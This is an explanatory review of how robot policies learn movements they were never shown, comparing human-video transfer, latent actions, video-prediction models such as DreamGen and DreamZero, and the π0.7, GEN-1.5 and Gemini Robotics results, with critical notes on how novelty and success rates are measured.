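Practice can't reinforce a movement that the robot never makes, so the first example has to come from somewhere else. Decades of video show people wiping tables, hammering nails and tying laces, and in 2023 Brohan and colleagues suggested that robots like RT-2 might learn new skills from videos of people. Researchers have since trained policies on recordings of people at work. They have also built models that predict the next few seconds of video and work out which commands would produce the predicted motion. So far, video prediction has given better evidence of new movements than training on human recordings.

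### Why a video of a person is not a demonstration

Behaviour cloning needs an action to go with every image, and a video of someone wiping a table contains only the images. The hand in the video has five fingers, while most robots have a two-fingered gripper. The human arm also differs from the robot's in length and joints, and in first-person video the camera moves with the wearer's head.

The handheld grippers that Generalist and others use avoid most of this, but they only record people who have agreed to work with a gripper in each hand.

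### Treating a hand as a gripper

The most direct solution is to estimate the hand's path from video and train on it as if it came from another robot. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried this with π0.5 in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They asked people to wear a head-mounted camera and small wrist cameras and to keep their hands in view. Software reconstructed the head camera's path through the room and the 3D positions of 17 points on each hand. The team used points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define a stand-in for the gripper, then calculated how its position and rotation changed over each action chunk. They used the head camera's movement in place of the robot base's movement.

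The human recordings have no signal for closing the gripper, because it is hard to tell from video how far a hand has opened around an object, so the policy learns when to grip only from robot data.

The team recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of these recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. Each test included something that only the human recordings showed:

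| Test | Shown only in human recordings | Score with robot data only (%) | Score with human data added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The kitchen | 32 | 71 |
| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom | 25 | 50 |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53 | 63 |
| Pack eggs | Sorting them by colour into two cartons | 57 | 78 |

With 20 to 40 attempts per experiment, the gain in table clearing could be due to chance, but the other gains are large. In the egg experiment, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons in no particular order, and a policy trained on them alone sorted little better than random guessing. When the training data also included video of people sorting eggs, the policy learned the rule.

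None of the four tests needed a new movement. The robot could already pick up an egg and put it in a carton, and the human recordings changed which carton it chose. The unfamiliar rooms and kitchen tools were new mostly in appearance. Wiping or hammering would have been a harder test, and the missing grip signal would probably matter more there.

Human recordings also helped only when the policy had already been trained on plenty of varied robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with versions of π0.5 pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their data for the target robots, and with a further version that added data from many other robots. Adding human recordings did not help at 0% or 25%. On the dresser, it did not help at 50% either, and may have done harm. The gains were clear from 75% upwards and largest with the other robots included.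 For the eggs, more varied robot data did little by itself, but it greatly increased the gains from human recordings.

The team thinks varied pretraining leads the network to represent a human hand and a gripper doing the same task in similar ways. When they plotted the network's internal results, human and robot recordings formed separate clusters after weak pretraining and overlapped after strong pretraining. This fits their explanation, but such a plot can't show that the overlap caused the transfer.

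They also found that human recordings were nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the target robot for the eggs and the dresser. For table clearing, human recordings were clearly less useful, and helped about as much as 400 demonstrations from a different make of arm.

### Coding the change between two frames

Most video on the web doesn't come from people who wear cameras and keep their hands in frame. Latent actions are a way to use it without tracking anything. A latent action is a short code that a network learns to produce for the change between two frames of video. In outline, the training works like this:

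1. An encoder network receives two frames, perhaps a second apart, and outputs a short code.
2. A decoder network receives the earlier frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the later frame.
3. The code is too short to hold a whole picture, so the encoder can reduce the error only by using it for what changed.

Developers can then train a policy on any captioned video to predict these codes from an image and an instruction. They use a smaller set of robot recordings to train the policy to match the codes to robot commands.

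The hand is rarely the only thing that changes in a video, so the code also has to describe things like a passing shadow or a swaying camera. To avoid this, *CLAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with recorded robot movements, and one network learns a fixed vocabulary of tokens for them. The researchers then train a video encoder so that its code for a clip of the robot matches the tokens for the commands the robot was carrying out. A separate vocabulary covers background changes. The encoder can then label human videos with the robot's tokens.

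Tying the codes to real commands makes them easier to use but may limit what they can represent. A vocabulary built from recordings of picking and placing may have a token for moving right but none for pressing down while moving right. CLAP mainly aims to carry over new objects, which don't need such a token.

### Predicting the scene before moving

A video model takes a picture and a sentence and generates the frames that might follow. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, argue that video models suit robots better than VLMs do, because VLMs learn from still images, while neighbouring frames in a video show how things move. They say VLA policies fail at "untie the shoelace", for example, if the skill is missing from the robot data.

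They use the name world action model for a policy that predicts both future video and the robot's actions. Let v be the images so far, v⁺ the future images, ℓ the instruction, q the robot's joint angles and a its next actions. The joint prediction splits into two factors:

p(v⁺, a | v, ℓ, q) = p(v⁺ | v, ℓ, q) · p(a | v, v⁺, q)

The first factor is a forecast of the video. The second is inverse dynamics, which means working out the commands that take the robot from one picture to another. The instruction appears only in the forecast.

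Suppose the instruction is "wipe the table". The predicted video has to show the gripper sliding the cloth across the spill. If the cloth moves 12 centimetres in 1.6 seconds, a robot that takes 30 commands a second needs 48 commands, each moving the gripper 2.5 millimetres. The inverse dynamics model that infers these commands may not need any recordings of wiping, because the robot has moved its gripper sideways in thousands of recordings of other tasks. The video model can learn what wiping looks like from web video.

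### Training on videos of things the robot never did

Jang, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested predicted video as training data in *DreamGen*. They fine-tuned a video model on 2,884 recordings of a humanoid robot picking things up and putting them down. They then gave it a photograph of a starting scene and an instruction with a new verb, such as "pour" or "iron", and generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviours. An inverse-dynamics network estimated the robot commands missing from these videos. By default, the team trained this network on the same recordings as the video model, which here contained only picking and placing. They fine-tuned GR00T N1, an open general policy, on the generated videos alone, and compared it with the same policy fine-tuned on the real pick-and-place recordings.

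| Score (%) | Real pick-and-place recordings | Generated videos of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Water flowers | 50 | 95 |
| Hit a keyboard | 0 | 90 |
| Pour water | 40 | 55 |
| Use a vacuum cleaner | 0 | 55 |
| Open a laptop | 0 | 45 |
| Iron a shirt | 0 | 20 |
| Light a candle | 10 | 15 |
| Close a lunchbox | 0 | 10 |
| Average of all 14 | 11.2 | 43.2 |

Some tasks gave partial credit, so the left-hand column overstates the baseline's performance. In the pouring task, for example, a robot earned half a success for picking up the bottle. Both versions of GR00T N1 had the same earlier training, so that training can't explain the difference between them.

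This is direct evidence that predicted video can add movements, because nobody drove the robot through ironing or vacuuming to make the fine-tuning data. However, Jang and colleagues describe their tasks as relatively simple and as using a limited part of the robot's range. Generating the videos also takes a lot of computation. Making 240,000 of them for a separate simulated benchmark took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of one processor's time per video.

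### A policy that predicts video as it works

Ye and colleagues' world action model, DreamZero, forecasts while the robot is moving. It builds on a video model with 14 billion parameters and generates video and actions together in 1.6-second chunks, using the flow-matching method that π0 uses for actions alone. The software then replaces the predicted frames with those the cameras recorded, so errors in one forecast don't carry over into the next.

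The first version took 5.7 seconds to compute each chunk, far too slow for a moving robot. The team cut this to 0.15 seconds with many optimisations and two high-end data-centre processors.

The DreamZero team trained the policy on about 500 hours of teleoperation with a two-armed AgiBot robot in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and shops. To keep the data varied, operators dropped each task after recording it 50 times and thought of a new one. The team also trained a version on a public dataset for the Franka arm. For comparison, they trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 further on the same AgiBot data. They tested all the policies in places and with objects that the data did not include.

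| Test | DreamZero (%) | Best pretrained VLA policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks in its data: task progress | 62.2 | 27.4 |
| AgiBot, 10 tasks absent from its data: task progress | 39.5 | 16.3 |
| Franka, 20 tasks with absent verbs: task progress | 49 | 33 |
| Franka, the same 20 tasks: full success | 22.5 | 12.5 |

DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the VLA policies on AgiBot tasks, both unseen and familiar, and both kinds of policy scored roughly 40% lower on the unseen tasks. Much of DreamZero's advantage therefore comes from learning better from varied recordings, which helps on familiar and new tasks alike, rather than from a special ability with new movements. Full successes were rare. In 40 attempts each at the unseen tasks on the Franka, DreamZero succeeded nine times, GR00T N1.6 five times and π0.5 three times.

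Ye and colleagues count a task as unseen if its combination of motion and object type is missing from the data, so unseen tasks vary widely in difficulty. The data includes stacking bowls, which is close to the unseen task of stacking cubes, and wiping a table, which has a lot in common with moving an iron across a shirt. DreamZero's best result was 85.7% for taking a hat off a mannequin, which is largely a grasp and a lift. Untying a shoelace has no such obvious counterpart in the data. The instructions also gave a good deal of help. The one for the shoelace was to grasp the two loops and pull them in opposite directions.

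Even so, the VLA policies seem to fail differently from DreamZero. They often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them some of their points. DreamZero's forecast usually showed an attempt at the requested task, and the robot followed the forecast.

The same model offers a simpler way to use human video, without hand tracking or latent actions. The team recorded 12 minutes of people doing nine of the unseen tasks and trained DreamZero further, using the clips only for video prediction. Average progress on these tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Using 20 minutes of video from another robot instead raised it to 55.4%. With standard errors of 8 to 10 points, chance could account for either gain. If the effect is real, developers could teach a task by filming someone doing it.

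### Which half is harder, the forecast or the movement?

In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025) tested a video model's forecasts separately from the network that turns the model's internal results into robot actions. They kept the video model's parameters fixed and trained only the action network, which was small. When they replaced the model's forecast with the real future from a recording of an expert, the robot succeeded almost every time, even when the video model had never trained on robot recordings. The robot did much worse with the model's own forecasts.

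For tasks like these, the movement is easy to find once the future is known, and most failures come from the forecast. Ye and colleagues saw the same in DreamZero. When they asked it to draw a line on a whiteboard, its video showed the left arm passing the marker to the right arm, so the robot passed the marker and drew nothing. In another trial, the video showed the robot picking up the bread before opening the oven, and the robot got stuck at the oven door with the bread in its gripper.

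On average, mimic-video did best when its video model took a single pass over pure noise and generated no recognisable video. What the video model had learned about motion was evidently useful without a finished video. Pai and colleagues suggest that more detailed forecasts did not help because finished videos contain small errors that were absent from the action network's training data.

On a simulated benchmark, the action network matched its VLM-based equivalent's best result with a tenth of the action data, and it reached 77% with one demonstration per task. On a real two-armed robot with human-like hands, mimic-video succeeded at two tasks in 72% and 93% of attempts, against 43% and 74% for a policy that, unlike mimic-video, had wrist cameras. Operators had demonstrated each of these tasks for about two hours. The experiments therefore show that a video model reduces the data needed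 to learn demonstrated movements, but they don't test movements that were never demonstrated.

### One picture in place of a video

π0.7 uses a lighter form of the same idea. The image model that draws its goal images, adapted from an open model with 14 billion parameters, receives the current camera images and the next short step, such as "open the fridge door", and shows the scene with that step complete. The software refreshes these goal images whenever the step changes, or after four seconds. π0.7 itself remains a VLA policy, with the goal images as an extra part of its prompt.

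The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify where to grip the handle or from which side. A picture with the gripper already on the handle shows both. The policy is then left mostly with inverse dynamics, working out the commands that lead from the current picture to the goal picture. In training, the goal is a frame from a few seconds later in the recording, and the policy learns to predict the recorded commands in between. Training went so much faster with goal images that Ai and colleagues included them in only a quarter of the examples. They also mixed in goal images from the image model so that the policy would learn to cope with imperfect ones.

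Goal images helped most where the policy had to choose a different way of doing something. They were critical for moving food from the microwave to the fridge, and they clearly improved shirt folding on a large robot that had no laundry recordings, apparently by showing grasps that suited its arms. On the new short tasks, such as wiping headphones, π0.7 did about equally well with and without them. These tasks come closest to new movements, and goal images don't seem to have made them possible.

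### What the pictures leave out

A video model can predict a movement that the robot cannot make. It is trained mostly on footage of people, and it doesn't learn the width of a particular gripper from web video. So it could easily generate video of a gripper sliding into the shirt sleeve that was too narrow for Physical Intelligence's robot.

Video models show a robot completing new behaviours more reliably after fine-tuning on recordings of that robot. In the DreamGen experiments, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether generated videos did so. It accepted at most 6% of the videos from each of four off-the-shelf models, but between 38% and 72% after each model had trained on 100 recordings of the robot.

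Force is a harder problem because a camera doesn't record it. A robot wiping a table with a cloth might aim for a point 1 or 10 millimetres below the surface. The gripper stops at the surface in both cases, so the two videos look almost the same, but the robot presses much harder with the deeper target. An inverse-dynamics network has to estimate the difference from small signs, such as a sponge flattening.

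No experiment here isolates the effect of missing force information. In DreamGen, ironing scored only 20%, but lighting a candle, which needs little force, scored 15%, and hitting a keyboard scored 90%. Ye and colleagues mention touch and force sensing only as signals that future models might predict. They also expect DreamZero to struggle with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key.

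Every system here still learns to turn pictures into actions from recordings of the robot's own commands, and Jang and colleagues call it an open question whether a robot could manage new behaviours without any. But the recordings don't have to include every task. DreamGen's inverse-dynamics network labelled ironing videos with actions after training on picking and placing. The recordings did have to cover the short motions that make up the tasks, which may be why variety mattered so much for DreamZero. It scored 50% on simple pick-and-place tests after training on 500 hours of varied recordings, against 33% after training on 500 hours that repeated 70 tasks.

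If a task requires the wrist to turn in a way that no recording shows, an inverse dynamics model has to extrapolate beyond its data, as the cloned policy does when a cup is beyond the end of the shelf. How much robot data would cover most household movements is unknown. Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero to a different two-armed robot using 55 recordings, about 30 minutes in total, and it could then follow instructions about objects absent from those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. They tested it only on variations of picking and placing, the movements that half an hour of data is most likely to cover.

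## How well do the newest policies perform tasks they were never shown?

Half an hour of recordings leaves out most household movements, but the newest general policies learn from so many tasks that their training data may include at least some examples of nearly all of them. In 2026 their makers began to report successes at tasks that nobody had deliberately demonstrated. The main reports concern π0.7 from Physical Intelligence (April), GEN-1.5 from Generalist (August) and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, which reached version 2.5 in November.

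The newest policies do far more than RT-2 could, but most of their successes use familiar movements on new objects, in a new order or on a different robot. Three or four may involve a new movement, but there is little evidence that they do.

### What goes into π0.7's prompt

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as RT-2's largest version. Its recordings are much more varied. They come from many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes, from public robot datasets, from first-person video of people, and from earlier policies' own attempts. Ai and colleagues left out the attempts that earlier policies had made in tests of generalisation, so π0.7 did not train on other policies' tries at those tests.

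Earlier policies in the series received a short description of the task. π0.7's prompt can hold much more:

- the whole task, such as "peel vegetables"
- the current step, such as "pick up the peeler"
- the speed, quality and mistake labels, and the goal images
- whether to output joint angles or gripper positions
- up to six earlier images from each camera, taken a second apart

During training, the software randomly leaves out parts of this input, including all the labels at once in 15% of the examples. The policy therefore learns to work with whichever parts it gets, and the instruction for each step can come from a person or another network, or be left out.

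The team first tested whether π0.7 would follow instructions in unfamiliar homes. They wrote 14 sequences of three to six instructions for four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the data. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6. It also did better than both on indirect requests at an office desk, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. These tests involve new appearances and arrangements. Ai and colleagues write that the training data was so broad that they could not easily measure how novel the kitchen and bedroom instructions were, so they made the desk requests deliberately odd.

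### Short tasks that nobody set out to record

The team then tested the robot zero-shot on four kinds of short task for which they had collected no robot data on purpose: pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a rice cooker, wiping office items such as a ruler and headphones with a cloth, and spinning things such as a desk fan and a set of gears.

Ai and colleagues report that the policy's success rate is often above 90% on tasks in the training data. It is between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks and on familiar tasks attempted with an unfamiliar robot. This lower range combines different kinds of novelty, so it does not show whether the robot did worse at spinning a fan than at wiping a ruler.

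The ranges also cover only the tasks that the team chose to report. The team says it can "often" get the robot to do a simple new task by asking, which implies that some requests fail, but the paper doesn't list the failures. It also gives scoring rules for only some tasks. The French press task earns a point if the plunger reaches the bottom, and the rice task has three points, for picking up the scoop, filling it and pouring. The paper gives no rules for wiping or spinning, so a reader can't tell how clean the headphones had to be or how far the fan had to turn.

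### Talking a robot through a long task

Longer tasks did not work from a single instruction. In their launch post, Ai and colleagues describe telling a robot only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, it did part of the job but never finished.

It did much better when a person broke the task into steps and gave them one at a time, which the team calls coaching: grasp the handle, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer. They also coached the robot through tipping imitation chips out of an air fryer and toasting a bagel, which involves an oven door, a knob and a plate from an overhead cupboard. These tasks could take up to five minutes. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly even with a coach, because they generally couldn't follow the individual commands.

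The team then replaced the coach. Let o be what the robot observes, ℓ the whole task and s the current step. π0.7 supplies the movements a for a given step:

p(a | o, ℓ, s)

A second network has to choose the step:

p(s | o, ℓ, earlier steps)

During coaching, a person gives the robot commands, and the software records the command for each moment. The team fine-tuned a copy of π0.7 on those records so that it could produce the commands itself. This training needed no teleoperation because the model was learning to output words. On five tasks, including the air fryer and bagel tasks, the robot performed roughly as well alone as it did with a live coach.

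Coaching is a useful way to teach a robot a new combination of steps. It takes less work than demonstration if talking is easier than driving two arms, but a person still has to be there for repeated sessions, and the paper doesn't report how many it took. The coach supplied the order of the steps, and π0.7 already had to be able to perform each one, so more commands would not have helped if the air fryer had needed a twist that the policy could not produce.

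### What a search of the training data found

Ai and colleagues wanted to know how the robot had learned about air fryers. After a long search, they found two of their own runs, recorded in a home, in which a robot closes an air fryer. One is labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer". They also found recordings of a Franka arm in the public DROID dataset, and they think images and text from the web contributed as well. The runs looked quite different from what the robot did in the tests.

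The paper, however, counts the air fryer as a task with no training episodes in the company's robot data, and mentions similar appliances only in human video and outside datasets. Both accounts can be right, because nobody had recorded the whole task. But closing the air fryer earns one of the four points for loading it, so the robot had a demonstration of something similar for a quarter of the score.

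Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may be hidden anywhere in so large a dataset, so they can't definitively say which tasks are "seen" or "unseen", and π0.7 may mostly be "remixing" what it learned. They reply that remixing is the essence of this kind of generalisation. They add that the practical result is much the same, because a user can ask for a task without collecting data for it.

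That is a good answer for a user whose task consists of common movements, but it is less helpful for predicting failures. If the 60% to 80% range comes only from tasks that resemble ones in the training data, it is weak evidence of how well a policy will perform a task that resembles none of them.

A better search would compare movements instead of words. Someone could take the gripper's path and points of contact from a successful attempt, find the most similar stretches in the recordings, and watch them. If the closest match to pressing the plunger were a robot squashing rubbish into a bin, a search for "French press" or "coffee" would miss it.

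### Folding shirts with arms that had never folded one

Most of Physical Intelligence's folding data came from a light, two-armed robot. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, for which they had no folding data. The UR5e arms are much longer and heavier, stand at the sides of the table, and have less precise grippers.

Each shirt started flat on the table. The robot earned a point for each of three folds and up to three more for neatness, and only a score of all six points counted as a success. For comparison, the team recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who had controlled robots for an average of 375 hours but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each operator made three attempts without a warm-up.

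| | π0.7 with goal images | Operators new to the task on this robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 80% | 80.6% |
| Task progress | 85.6% | 90.9% |

The comparison measures how well people and the policy transfer a skill to an awkward machine. It does not show that π0.7 folds as well as a trained UR5e operator, because the operators would presumably improve with practice. The numbers are also less exact than they look. The 80.6% success rate apparently didn't come from 30 scored attempts, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%. The paper doesn't report how many attempts the robot made. If it made about 30, chance alone could move its score by some 15 points either way.

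On the smaller robot, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits those arms better. Ai and colleagues note that this strategy differs from the one in the folding data. But π0.7 had also trained on UR5e recordings of other tasks, such as putting a bag in a backpack and nesting plastic containers, which may well include many grasps from above. The policy could have combined the folding steps from one robot with the usual grasp of the other.

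The gap between robots affects how well a task transfers, even in the easier cases. When several kinds of robot had supplied data for setting a table, π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all managed it on a robot with no data for that task. When only the UR5e arms had supplied data for the backpack and container tasks and the smaller robot had to do them, π0.5 did very badly while π0.6 and π0.7 coped. When the small two-armed robot had supplied the data for putting shirts in a bag and a single UR5e arm had to do it, π0.7 was clearly best. People driving the small robot had held the bag open with one arm and filled it with the other. The UR5e had no second arm to hold the bag, so it reached in from above.

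### One demonstration as a prompt

GEN-1.5 instead takes its instructions from a recording of somebody doing the task. Generalist trained it from scratch on recordings of physical work, so it is apparently not a VLA policy in the strict sense, but it does the same job and has the same need for examples. It takes in the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor data and outputs 100 movements a second. An operator can fill part of those 30 seconds with the recording, and the robot then attempts the task at once, with no change to the model's parameters.

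Generalist did not train the model to do this and finds it hard to explain why it works. One of its hypotheses is that the model learned to do it because physical work is repetitive. If a warehouse worker packs an item every eight seconds, the best guide to their next movement is what they did eight seconds ago, adjusted for where the next item is. A network that learns to predict movements this way can do the same with any demonstration in its 30-second window, even though going from a recording to a live scene is unlike anything in training.

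The company tested ten short tasks, including undoing a zip, opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet:

| What GEN-1.5 had for each task | Average success |
|---|---|
| One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, as a prompt | 59% |
| About 50 demonstrations (5 minutes), with 10 small updates to the parameters | 83% |

The standard deviations are 10 and 9 points, but Generalist doesn't say how many attempts it made at each task. It describes the tasks as simple and short, and says that skills learned from a prompt are currently more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning. In one test on a new task, though, a single update on one minute of data gave a success rate of 66.5%, whereas earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of updates.

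None of these ten results is zero-shot, because each request comes with a demonstration of the movement, but they show how little new information the model needs for each task. Ten updates changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, and Generalist compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". People often undo zips and open jars, so hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded work must include both.

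When the prompt contained one demonstration of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it, Generalist's robot did both in sequence and made the connecting movements itself. Generalist also prompted the real robot with demonstrations recorded in a simulator, although the model had never trained on simulated data, and sometimes with demonstrations a person gave with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras. It reports no success rates for these tests.

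GEN-1.5's most surprising behaviour came after fine-tuning. Generalist fine-tuned the model on five minutes of recordings of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot had a banana instead of the brush, it swept the block in with the banana. When it had a dustpan, it picked the block up on the pan and tipped it into the bowl. In a similar test, a robot that had only learned to put a block in a bowl first removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl. Generalist gives no success rates for these tests, so it is unclear how often the robots improvise successfully. It says the model improvises more strongly the less it has been fine-tuned, presumably because a lightly adjusted model keeps more of what it learned before.

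### What Google DeepMind has reported

Google DeepMind published separate scores for different kinds of novelty when it released Gemini Robotics 1.5, a VLA model built on its Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, these were the model's average progress scores, where 1 would be perfect:

| Test | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 0.83 |
| Changed appearance | 0.81 |
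| Changed instruction | 0.76 |
| New task | 0.70 |
| Changed action | 0.54 |

The last two rows show that the model did better on new tasks than on tests that presumably required the arm to move differently. A new task need not require an unfamiliar movement, and this result is what one would expect if the model has more trouble with new movements than with new task names. Google DeepMind (2025) paired the model with a second one that reasons about the scene, and said in its launch post that the pair could generalise to longer tasks and more varied surroundings.

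The July 2026 generation added control of a whole humanoid and finer work with the hands, such as tying knots. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically under 200 examples. This adaptation is fine-tuning on a new robot body, and it didn't always work well. Google DeepMind (2026) tested the smaller version on the SO101, a robot included only in the fine-tuning stage of its training. Success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as data per task increased, while the previous generation never exceeded 6.7%.

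π0.7 needed no new data for the shirt task on the UR5e arms, but it had already learned to control those arms on other tasks. The SO101 was new to Google's model, and with the least data the robot almost always failed.

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents version 2.5 as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety, shifting the emphasis away from novelty. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that success at picking up pastries with tongs rose from 5% to 100%, untying a ribbon from 0% to 70%, and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. 智东西 doesn't say whether any of these tasks was missing from the training data. Across more than 200 tasks, Google reports that success rose by 30% to 100% relative to the earlier model, depending on the type of task, so it at most doubled.

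The model also sorted car parts at Mercedes-Benz plants with 96% success, but it had practised the task. The head of Apptronik, which made the robot, credits a few weeks of further training. Google did not publish the number of attempts or how long the task took, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

### Why outside tests look so much worse

Researchers who test other people's policies on unfamiliar tasks usually report much lower scores. AGNOSTOS, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, has 23 simulated tasks that are missing from its training set. None of the VLA policies tested on it generalised well, and neither did models pretrained on video of people or models trained only on recordings from the same simulator.

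The benchmark's designers also proposed a method, X-ICM, that prompts a language model with demonstrations of *other* tasks and has it plan the actions for the new one. This is harder than GEN-1.5's setup, where the prompt shows the task itself. The choice of demonstrations matters a great deal, because irrelevant ones don't help.

π0.5 fully succeeded in only 3 of 40 real-robot attempts (7.5%) at Ye and colleagues' tasks with unfamiliar verbs. By comparison, Ai and colleagues report 60% to 80% for π0.7.

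Part of the gap exists because the tests covered different policies. Outside teams have mostly tested models that they can download, and π0.5 is two versions older than π0.7. Physical Intelligence's own results for π0.5 are consistent with the outside ones. The model did very badly at the coached kitchen tasks and at packing a backpack on an unfamiliar robot. π0.7 is only modestly larger, with 5 billion parameters compared with more than 3 billion for π0.5, so its broader data and richer prompts are more likely reasons for the improvement.

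Preparation differs too, since several outside testers first fine-tuned the policy on a small set of recordings. Chen and colleagues found that policies fine-tuned this way tend to replay familiar behaviour. A policy trained mostly on real camera images may also struggle with simulated ones for reasons unrelated to movement. The companies tested their policies in the real world, on robots that their recordings already covered.

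The tasks were also chosen differently. A benchmark's designers fix a list of tasks and report every score on it. Ai and colleagues first noticed π0.7's ability to combine skills when they asked it to operate various kitchen appliances, and then built tests around what they had seen. Tasks found this way tend to be ones the policy can do, though it is legitimate to study a success more closely. AGNOSTOS's designers had no reason to favour a particular policy's strengths. The companies' tasks are also often short.

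Scores from only a few attempts are noisy. A policy with a true success rate of 70% would score 50% or lower, or 90% or higher, in about three out of ten tests of ten attempts each. Noise of this size could blur the difference between scores of 60% and 80%, but it is very unlikely to make a 70% policy succeed only 3 times in 40.

The clearest comparison would test π0.7, GEN-1.5 and Gemini Robotics 2.5 on the same tasks, chosen by someone other than their developers. This would separate the effect of better policies from the effect of easier tests, but it would not show how new each task was.

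### Which of these could be a new movement?

Some of the companies' own descriptions help to answer that question. The illustrations in π0.7's launch post show sample training instructions, and one is "wipe the counter". The paper also groups several of its test tasks under skills that were in the training data. Setting the new tasks beside these gives the following picture:

| What the robot did | Closest material in the training data | Kind of novelty |
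|---|---|---|
| π0.7 wiped headphones and a ruler | Wiping a counter; drying a glass door | New appearance |
| π0.7 scooped rice into a cooker | Scooping coffee beans into a grinder | New appearance |
| π0.7 pressed a French press plunger | Making espresso, which includes tamping the grounds | New combination, or a slight new movement |
| π0.7 spun a desk fan and gears | Taking the lid off a jar | Possibly a new movement |
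| π0.7 loaded an air fryer with a coach | Closing an air fryer; other appliances | New combination |
| π0.7 folded shirts with UR5e arms | Folding with a smaller robot; other tasks with UR5e arms | New robot body |
| GEN-1.5 undid a zip after one demonstration | The demonstration in its prompt | Not zero-shot |
| GEN-1.5 swept with a banana | Sweeping with a brush | New appearance |
| GEN-1.5 lifted a block with a dustpan | Nothing similar, by Generalist's search | Possibly a new movement |
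| Gemini Robotics 2.5 swept, untied and folded | Not reported | Cannot be sorted |

Brohan and colleagues gave wiping as an example of something RT-2 could not do. π0.7 succeeded in wiping headphones, most likely because the newer data contain wiping. This is a real advance in what the robot can do, but it may not mean that RT-2's limit has been overcome. π0.7 did have to adapt the movement to a small curved object that can slide away.

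Spinning a fan is a better candidate for a behaviour the policy was never shown. The robot has to push a blade sideways and let go while it is still moving, whereas it keeps hold of a jar lid as it turns. None of the training tasks that Ai and colleagues describe involves quite this contact. But the movement is very simple, close to nudging an object along a table, and a dataset this varied probably includes many nudges. The French press needs steady downward force, which RT-2's demonstrations lacked but training on espresso-making may have supplied. Success on such short tasks dropped when the team removed the most varied data, which fits the idea that the policy relies on similar movements in its training data.

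The UR5e arms' grasp from above may be a behaviour the policy was never shown, but only if the arms' other recordings contain no such grasps. That would be odd, since these robots pack bags and stack containers.

Scooping with a dustpan is the strongest candidate for a behaviour GEN-1.5 was never shown. Scooping involves different contacts from sweeping, and the brush demonstrations the model had just learned from suggested sweeping. Generalist says that, to the best of its knowledge, no recording shows a dustpan used in this way. It searched the language descriptions of 1,891,392 recorded scenes and found that the nearest ones bore little resemblance to the task. But a search of descriptions can miss similar actions in other tasks, such as a cook lifting an egg on a spatula or a worker tipping screws out of a tray, and either would supply most of the movement. The result is promising but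 remains anecdotal without a search by movement and a count of how often the robot succeeded.
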